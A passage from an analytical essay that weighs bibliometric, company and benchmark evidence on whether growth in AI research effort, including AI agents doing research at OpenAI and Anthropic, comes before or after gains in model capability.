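The finding on perseverance is the most relevant to timing. If the groups that set records had already been working on the benchmark for a while, some of the effort behind a jump came before it. But a group may also persevere because it has succeeded, in which case the result came first. Persistent groups also make more attempts, which raises their chance of setting a record even if they are no more skilled than others. If each result has an independent 10% chance of setting a record, a group that reports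 ten results has a 65% chance of setting at least one.

Martínez-Plumed and colleagues call an improvement in the state of the art "a watershed for many community members". This implies that members' behaviour changed after a gain, but they could have left for a harder benchmark or joined to build on the new result. The finding therefore doesn't show that the number of researchers rises after a gain.

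The study covers only popular benchmarks, and the researchers warn against extending its results to others. Because benchmarks become popular by attracting people, the study leaves out those that improved sharply but attracted nobody and those that attracted a crowd only briefly. A lead-lag study would need both kinds to tell whether crowds and breakthroughs usually go together.

### Moves into AI

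Lu, Bao and colleagues (2026) followed researchers on a much larger scale in *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion*. They used 7.18 million English-language computer-science papers from OpenAlex, published between 1990 and 2025. AI's share of these papers rose from 40% in 2017 to over 55% in 2025.

For each year, they labelled authors as working in AI, systems or theory, depending on which field most of their papers were in. They counted a move whenever an author's label changed from one active year to the next. Among 3.7 million authors with at least two papers, they found 918,862 moves, 53.8% of them into AI.

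That percentage alone is a poor measure of how many people AI gained, because a researcher who alternates between AI and systems also makes half of their changes into AI. About 494,000 changes ended in AI. The other 424,000 were either departures from AI or moves between systems and theory. Over the 36 years, migration therefore brought AI a net gain of at least 70,000 researchers, if all 424,000 were departures, and at most 494,000, if none were.

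Lu and colleagues report net inflows into AI in every year of their data, so researchers were already moving towards AI long before AlexNet appeared in 2012. That breakthrough may have sped up the migration.

The AI label is also broad enough to include recommender systems, fuzzy logic and even QR codes, so many of the people who moved never worked on a machine-learning benchmark. Errors in author identifiers can also hide moves. The team checked 100 names by hand for profiles that merged different people, and found 96% correct. But Porter found that OpenAlex often makes the opposite error and splits one person into two profiles, which can make a researcher who changes fields look like a newcomer.

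Researchers at the 82nd percentile of earlier publication output are the most likely to move into AI. New arrivals who publish this much would probably raise AI's paper count faster than its author count. Lu and colleagues describe those most likely to move as mid-career, with the chance peaking at age 31.8. However, their supplement measures academic age from a researcher's first paper, which would put the peak more than three decades into a career.

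### New ideas after AlexNet and the Transformer

Lu and colleagues also treated each noun in a title or abstract as an idea. An idea counts as new in the first year when at least ten papers use it and at least ten use it the year after. The share of new ideas rose sharply around AlexNet and again around the Transformer, the 2017 design behind today's language models, and declined after each. They found the same cycle in structural biology after the spread of cryo-electron microscopy, a way of imaging frozen molecules, and after AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins.

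The measure has a built-in delay, which weakens this apparent evidence that researchers follow breakthroughs. It dates an idea to the year the idea catches on, even if someone invented it years earlier. It could also miss ten papers by a small group if the group used a term in only one year. The published curves are three-year rolling averages, so it is hard to tell whether a rise began a year before or a year after a breakthrough.

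The number of ideas in use grew towards a ceiling in each period and then fell below it, modestly after AlexNet and severely after the Transformer. The authors see a similar downturn beginning after 2022, when large language models took off, but say that period is too short for a definitive claim. Their data end in 2025, and a stable noun has to last into the next year, so 2024 is the last year they can classify.

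They conclude that a successful approach draws so much attention that it uses up the variety the next breakthrough would come from. If they are right, extra researchers add less when they all work on the same approach, which would lower λ. Their measure of concentration rose after 2017, from 0.26 to 0.33 in eight years. It is a Gini coefficient, which runs from 0 when attention is spread evenly across keywords to nearly 1 when it is extremely concentrated. But large language models, the next breakthrough on their own list, arrived about five years into that period, so narrowing attention did not prevent it.

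The study measures topics and people, not benchmark scores. It covers three breakthroughs, all chosen in hindsight, so it cannot show how often a similar influx of researchers led to no breakthrough. Lu and colleagues say that bibliometric signals do not reliably identify which line of research will start the next cycle.

### The missing test

Nobody appears to have published a test of whether changes in paper or author counts come before or after benchmark gains. Two studies collect the kind of data such a test needs, measuring research activity for particular benchmarks or topics, but neither runs the test.

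Tolan, Pesole and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring the occupational impact of AI*, used research activity on 328 benchmarks to estimate which jobs AI was most likely to affect. They measured activity instead of progress because rates of progress on different benchmarks are hard to compare. They counted the documents that mention each benchmark in AITopics, an archive of AI papers, news and blog posts, and scaled the counts to add up to 100% each year. They warn that activity "is not necessarily a good proxy of future AI progress" because breakthroughs don't always appear where people put in the most work. Yet their method assumes that high activity corresponds to breakthroughs or significant progress that could soon reach real applications, and they do not test this assumption against benchmark scores.

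These counts would also be a poor early warning of breakthroughs. News articles tend to follow results, so an archive that includes them will make activity look later than it was. A benchmark's share can fall while more people work on it, if other benchmarks grow faster. Some of the series are too smooth to show whether researchers arrived before or after a breakthrough. A straight line accounts for 94% of the variation in ImageNet's share, which leaves little of the sudden change that a lead-lag test relies on.

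Clark, Miller and Gelles (2021) compared paper counts with benchmark scores in *Measuring AI Development*. One topic was re-identification, the task of recognising the same person or object in footage from different cameras. The number of papers on it grew by 40% a year between 2010 and 2020, from 27 to 799. The best score on their chosen benchmark, MSMT17, nearly doubled after 2018.

Scores on MSMT17 can't establish whether the growth in papers came before the gains. Papers rose from 142 in 2014 to 545 in 2018, but researchers introduced MSMT17, a harder test than the existing ones, only in 2017. It therefore has no scores from the years when the number of papers began rising quickly, and earlier benchmarks may have recorded large gains in those years.

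Clark and colleagues also attribute recent progress in re-identification to breakthroughs in image recognition between 2010 and 2015. Image recognition probably improved first, then researchers applied the new methods to re-identification, and scores there rose. Research effort could therefore precede gains in a test limited to re-identification but follow them in a test of computer vision as a whole.

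Papers with Code's archive would support a better test, because it links scores to papers and their authors. An analyst could count the authors who report results on each benchmark in each half-year, then run the test across the 654 benchmarks with at least five record scores. Giving each half-year its own constant would remove the effect of anything that raised scores equally on all benchmarks, such as cheaper computers. The count should leave out papers that set a record, since each would otherwise count as both effort and gain. The count would still miss people whose failed attempts went unpublished, and the archive contains only about a third of the records.

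### The case that effort comes first

Some research effort always comes before a score improves, but it may not show up in paper or author counts. Lu and colleagues note that the approach now dominating AI spent decades as a minority programme that most of the field had discarded. If a group that will eventually succeed doubles from 20 people to 40 in a field of 1,000, the field's author count rises by only 2%, which is easily lost in ordinary yearly growth. The persevering communities that Martínez-Plumed and colleagues found fit this account, in which the important effort is early and concentrated in a few teams.

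Ott and colleagues found a slight cluster of large gains on language benchmarks around 2018–2019, after a burst of new benchmarks in 2015–2018. This order doesn't show that researchers arrived before the breakthroughs, because gains can't be measured on a benchmark until someone has built it. The same order would appear even if all the new effort came in response to earlier progress. For vision benchmarks, they found a wide array of patterns that "elude simple narratives about benchmark intensity and progress".

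### The case that effort follows

Researchers have good reasons to join a field after it has succeeded, because they can then see which method works, start from published models and apply for new funding. Tolan and colleagues observe that benchmarks attract the most activity when people believe breakthroughs are happening or about to happen, and less when a problem seems solved or too hard. Ott and colleagues date the start of intense work and continuous progress on image classification to 2013, the year after AlexNet.

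Researchers who arrive after a breakthrough may still contribute to gains, because a typical breakthrough leaves many smaller improvements to find. In the invented field, suppose that each surge of papers raised the gain two years later from 0.1 to 0.2. Gains and papers would then drive each other, but a test with only a one-year lag would miss the effect of papers on gains. Author counts would help predict how long progress lasts after the original jump, but not the jump itself.

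This is the most plausible account of the broad influx into AI, because it fits both the incentives and the few dates available. The evidence is still indirect and comes mostly from a handful of famous breakthroughs.

### The case that something else drives both

Cheaper computing or a new method can attract researchers and raise scores at the same time. Clark and colleagues note that the number of papers on re-identification and speaker recognition grew alongside deep learning, larger datasets and more computing power. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that computing accounts for roughly 45% of progress on ImageNet, which somewhat supports this explanation.

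A shared cause can also make papers appear to drive benchmark gains. Suppose computing becomes much cheaper, and researchers publish the first papers using it after one year but need two years to tune a record-breaking model. The surge in papers comes a year before the jump in scores and passes the lead-lag test, even though cutting the number of papers would not have changed the scores.

The standard remedy is to include past computing power in both equations, to test whether effort still improves the prediction. This works badly with only nine usable years, because each extra variable leaves less data for estimating the effects of the others, and computing power and author numbers have often grown together. A hiring programme that paid for researchers but not for computers would help separate their effects, because only one of the two possible causes would change.

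## Author counts and progress at the leading language-model companies

An author count measures the effort behind the best benchmark scores only if the people who achieve them publish papers. Academic researchers, whose careers depend on publishing, once built most of the large models in machine learning but now build almost none.

In *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning*, Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues (2024) studied 650 notable models. They called a model large if its training compute was in the top quarter for its time. Academic labs built about 65% of the large models in the early 2010s and about 10% in the early 2020s, while company-only teams built about 81% in 2022. The main reasons for this shift are money, access to big clusters of chips, and the engineers needed to run them. At NeurIPS in 2021, teams with a company member reported hardware about five times as powerful as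 other teams did.

Academics still write about language models, and many now study models that companies have released, such as Google's BERT. NeurIPS papers about BERT and its variants rose from 20 in 2019 to 65 in 2021. Such papers raise the author count for language processing after the model they study has already set its records.

Stanford HAI lists 95 notable models from 2025, of which companies built 87 and universities built one. Epoch AI picks the models by hand, so the list is not a census. The developers of 80 of the 95 did not release the training code. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have also stopped disclosing parameter counts, dataset sizes and training times for several of their largest models. Without details of how a company built a model, an analyst can't learn from its papers how many people worked on it.

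A field-wide author count can therefore be wrong in either direction. If more and more authors only study released models, the count grows too fast and the estimate of r, the returns to research, is too low. If companies hire quickly and their recruits stop publishing, the count grows too slowly and the estimate is too high.

### Staff, payroll and experiments at four companies

Three figures from company accounts can substitute for author counts: staff numbers, payroll, and spending on computing for experiments. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu combined them in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* Their data cover OpenAI from 2016, DeepMind from 2014, Anthropic from 2022 and the Chinese company DeepSeek from 2023, all up to 2024. That makes 25 yearly observations, though their main regressions use 27.

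They wanted to know how far researchers can stand in for computing power. If researchers can replace it, a company that adds staff, human or artificial, can speed up progress without buying more chips. If not, the extra staff will wait for experiments to finish. In the idea production function, Whitfill and Wu replaced research effort with a mixture of research compute K and staff L:

F = (γ · K^ρ + (1 − γ) · L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

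γ sets the weight on compute, and σ is the elasticity of substitution. Above 1, each input can largely replace the other. Below 1, the scarcer input holds back the whole. At exactly 1 the formula becomes the Cobb–Douglas function that Douglas and Verstyuk used. The table shows how much the mixture grows if a company adds staff and keeps its compute fixed, assuming equal weights and equal starting amounts.

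| σ | Ten times the staff | A hundred times the staff |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No change | No change |
| 0.89 | 2.9-fold | 7.3-fold |
| 1 | 3.2-fold | 10-fold |
| 2.58 | 4.6-fold | 35-fold |

To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu assumed that companies buy the cheapest mixture that does the job. A company then shifts towards compute as compute gets cheaper relative to staff, and σ measures how strongly it shifts:

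log(K/L) = σ · log(w/p) + constant

Here w is the wage and p is the price of compute. Suppose the price of compute halves relative to wages. If companies then use twice as much compute per employee, σ is 1. If they use six times as much, σ is about 2.58, and if they use the same amount, σ is 0.

Each of the four series involves guesswork:

- **Staff** numbers come from PitchBook, a business database that does not separate researchers from sales or office staff. The estimate is still sound if researchers' share of the staff stayed constant.
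- **Wages** come from financial statements for DeepMind (2014–2023) and OpenAI (2016–2018). For other years and companies, Whitfill and Wu used job advertisements, salary websites and news reports.
- **Compute prices** are rental rates for the chips each company probably used that year.
- **Research compute** is the weakest. The Information, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024. Whitfill and Wu applied that ratio to every company in every year.

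### Two estimates that disagree

With these data σ is 2.58, so staff and compute look like good substitutes. Whitfill and Wu then tried a second version, reasoning that researchers need to test ideas at close to the size of the newest models. As those models grow, the same amount of compute allows fewer useful tests. The second version therefore replaces research compute with the number of experiments a company could run at the scale of its latest models, which is research compute divided by training compute. This adds training compute as a control in the regression, and the estimate of σ falls to −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra staff achieve nothing without more experiments.

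The two versions give different results because compute became much cheaper relative to wages, while a full-size experiment became more expensive. Companies bought far more compute per employee, but the largest models grew so fast that the price of one full-size experiment still rose. Companies did not replace experiments with people.

The table gives the estimates from several variations, with standard errors in brackets.

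| Variation | σ with research compute | σ with large experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.58 (0.34) | −0.10 (0.18) |
| Only 2020 onwards | 1.49 (0.67) | −0.77 (0.46) |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 (0.45) | −0.13 (0.13) |
| DeepMind alone | 2.30 (0.56) | −0.01 (0.28) |
| Compute prices calculated differently | 0.89 (0.10) | −0.13 (0.12) |
| Local wages as an instrument | 2.77 (0.31) | 0.13 (0.38) |

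Whitfill and Wu describe all these results as qualitatively similar, but a σ of 0.89 is below 1 and a σ of 2.58 is above it. Changing how they calculate the price of compute changes the result from substitutes to mild complements, or at least to a value statistically indistinguishable from Cobb–Douglas. The estimate for 2020 onwards is also within one standard error of 1.

The second version has a more basic problem, which is that research compute is always a third of training compute, so the number of possible large experiments is the same for every company in every year. Training compute therefore appears on both sides of the regression, and the coefficient on prices depends only on staff numbers. Leaving out research compute and using the number of staff instead would give the same −0.10 with its sign reversed. The estimate shows that staff numbers hardly changed with relative prices when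 training compute was held fixed, which is very indirect evidence about whether people can replace experiments. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that the constant ratio could make this version badly wrong.

### What readers objected to

One reader of an early draft calculated that the method puts the cost of OpenAI's research compute at about $30 million, although OpenAI spent at least $1 billion on it in 2024. The method starts from the training compute of notable models, so it misses most of the compute a company uses. Whitfill and Wu replied that the gap does not bias σ as long as it is unrelated to prices. That is true, but compute prices fell steadily over the decade, so this condition fails if the gap steadily widened or narrowed, and nobody outside the companies can check whether it did.

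Another objection is that better algorithms may let researchers run the same experiment with less computing, so that experiments became cheaper much faster than chips did. Whitfill and Wu accepted that, in that case, their first version overstates how readily companies substitute. With smooth trends, the corrected σ is a weighted average of 2.58 and 1. If chips halve in price relative to wages every two years, and software halves the computing an experiment needs every eight months, σ is about 1.4. The second version is unaffected because better software makes experiments and training runs cheaper by the same proportion.

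A third reader doubted that these companies minimise costs. Fast-growing companies can't hire good researchers as quickly as they would like, and they may buy chips at a discount that rental prices don't reflect. Their mix of staff and compute would then differ from the cheapest one, and the price equation would not recover σ. Whitfill and Wu also treat all staff as equally able, so they don't weight staff by wage, unlike other analysts.

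The bigger gap for a forecaster is that neither version includes a measure of progress, so the data can't show whether a company with more staff improved its models faster. Whitfill and Wu estimated how companies divide their budgets and left λ, the effort elasticity, for future work.

### How fast language models improved

The main historical estimate of progress in software comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected results for 231 models from 2012 to 2023 on three standard collections of text. The score is the model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next word. A scaling law relates the loss to the number of parameters N and the amount of training data D:

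loss = A/N^a + B/D^b

Ho and colleagues assume that parameters (N) and training data (D) both become more effective over time, as Erdil and Besiroglu do for vision. For example, a 2020 model might perform like a 2015 model with ten times as many parameters. Training compute is proportional to N × D, so the growth rate of software efficiency is the sum of the two effects' growth rates. Ho and colleagues compared about 90 versions of the equation and found that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months, with a wide range of about 2 to 22 months.

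At that pace, better algorithms between 2014 and 2023 improved models as much as using about 22,000 times more compute would have. Training compute itself grew about a million-fold, so it accounts for more of the improvement. Ho and colleagues warn that no pair of models in their data shows an efficiency gain even half as large as 22,000-fold. As in vision, part of the efficiency gain appears only at large scale.

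They also tested whether progress sped up, by allowing a different pace before and after each year from 2016 to 2020. The later pace was faster in every case, but the difference was clear only for 2017, the year the Transformer was introduced. They say the test could easily miss a moderate change, so it is weak evidence for or against a speedup. That leaves one average rate for the decade, and a hint of a faster second half, to compare with the growth in researchers.

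Loss in predicting text covers only the first stage of building a modern model. In November 2026 OpenAI published this measure for its own models, and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that it changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, nearly three years apart. Most progress in those years came from later training and from models that reason at length before answering. The method of Ho and colleagues would have missed most of what OpenAI's researchers achieved in that period.

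METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures finished models by their time horizon, which is the time a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months and has reached up to 27 hours for public models. It was about an hour in March 2025.

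The growth rate of METR's time horizons is better established than their length. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a plausible systematic error could make the horizons too long or too short by a factor of 2.3. Most of the tasks also have checkable answers. The models did much worse on tasks that need judgment, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful.

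Records of real work give much shorter horizons. OpenAI estimates in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) that in October its agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, completed 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. If the log-odds of success fall by the same amount each time a task doubles in length, these rates imply a horizon of about 50 minutes in March and a little over two hours in October, a doubling every five months. That pace is close to METR's, but the October horizon is about a twelfth of 27 hours.

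This is a rough calculation from two rates at each date, and OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed which tasks they hand over to agents. It partly supports *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, in which Ramez Naam uses OpenAI's and Google's data to argue that benchmark trends exaggerate both what agents can do at work and how fast they are improving. The trends clearly exaggerate the length of the tasks agents can do at work, but Naam's evidence for slower growth uses tasks that agents complete 80% of the time, where the result may differ.

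### Setting progress beside staff and compute

| Series | Growth in a year | How well known |
|---|---|---|
| World stock of AI computing power, since 2022 | 3.3-fold | Estimated |
| Training compute of notable models, up to 2023 | 4-fold | Estimated, sometimes from hardware details |
| Research compute at the leading companies | Unknown | Guessed from one ratio for OpenAI |
| Research staff at the leading companies | Unknown | Only estimates of total staff |
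| Software efficiency of language models, 2012–2023 | 2.8-fold | Estimated, with a range of 1.5- to 64-fold |
| Length of task completed half the time | 10-fold | Measured on tasks with mostly checkable answers |

When a company discloses too little, Epoch AI sometimes infers a model's training compute from its benchmark scores, as Stanford HAI explains. Using such an estimate to explain the same scores would be circular.

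A forecaster most needs the values in the two unknown rows. If software efficiency grows 2.8-fold a year, r would be about 2.6 if research staff grew by half every year and 1.5 if they doubled. If effort were better measured by compute, which grows 3.3-fold a year, r would be 0.9, the only one of the three figures below the threshold of 1. In vision research, larger gains went with more compute, so that field gives no reason to leave compute out.

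### Agents as research effort

Even a perfect staff list no longer accounts for all the research done at these companies, because AI agents now do some of it. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) reports that in mid-August the company's agents worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work in the research organisation. Before June, the agents had worked less than the humans. By October, each researcher was running 5.7 agent-workdays per calendar day, up from 0.5 in May, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) and Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026). For a researcher on a five-day week, that is about eight agent-workdays per day worked.

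Two estimates of how much agents increased the effective size of OpenAI's research staff in the same month differ more than fivefold. Counting a day of agent work as a day of human work gives a ninefold increase. In a survey of 101 staff, the median respondent would have given up 40% of the team's headcount to keep the best coding agents for three months. By that answer, 60 people with agents are worth 100 without them, so agents multiply the staff by about 1.7.

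In a separate question, the median respondent would have given up 30% of the team's compute to avoid losing 40% of its staff. If the two losses would slow research equally, the Cobb–Douglas exponent on compute is 0.59. The Information reported that OpenAI spent $1 billion on research compute and $700 million on salaries in 2024, so compute's share of the two was also 59%. The match may be a coincidence, since the survey answers are guesses about a hypothetical trade. With that exponent, multiplying the staff by 1.7 while holding compute fixed raises total research input by only about 23%.

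Money is also an awkward measure of effort. In October, the median OpenAI researcher used agents worth $2,400 a day at the prices customers pay, or about $880,000 a year at that rate. Emberson finds in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* that this value has recently doubled about once a month. But OpenAI's costs differ from its list prices, and a price cut would make effort appear to fall even if the agents did the same work.

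Agents also do some kinds of research work much better than others. OpenAI estimates that they succeed at 79% of tasks that involve monitoring a training run, but only 35% of those that involve launching one and 25% of those that involve writing code for the systems that run finished models. The researchers OpenAI interviewed credited humans with all the central ideas in GPT-6 Astra, but Infobae reports that some people who worked on the first stage of training GPT-6.2 Astra said they had developed ideas with an agent. If good ideas are what limit progress, a count of agent hours greatly overstates the growth in effort. The human part of the count is broad too, because OpenAI includes managers and people who build infrastructure as researchers.

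A forecaster can compare this surge with progress at Anthropic, where METR spent 11 weeks with internal data. *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, in The Indian Express, reports that scores on the company's version of Epoch AI's capability index have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Faster growth in training compute does not explain this. Rodriguez writes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that a hiring spree might have started the acceleration but can't explain why it lasted. METR's best guess is that about 80% of the acceleration comes from using AI in research.

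If this is right, neither author counts nor staff numbers would have predicted the largest recent change in the pace of progress at a leading company. But the evidence is hard to check because Anthropic removed most of what METR found convincing from the published report. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA y ahora sus modelos avanzan al doble de velocidad que antes* (2026) adds that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the speed-up. It also notes that the index covers tasks that are easy to verify.

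Anthropic's staff estimated in informal polls that the latest internal model made them about 12 times as productive, but progress only doubled. Taken at face value, these figures imply that doubling the effective staff speeds up progress by about 21%, though METR considers the polls very weak evidence.
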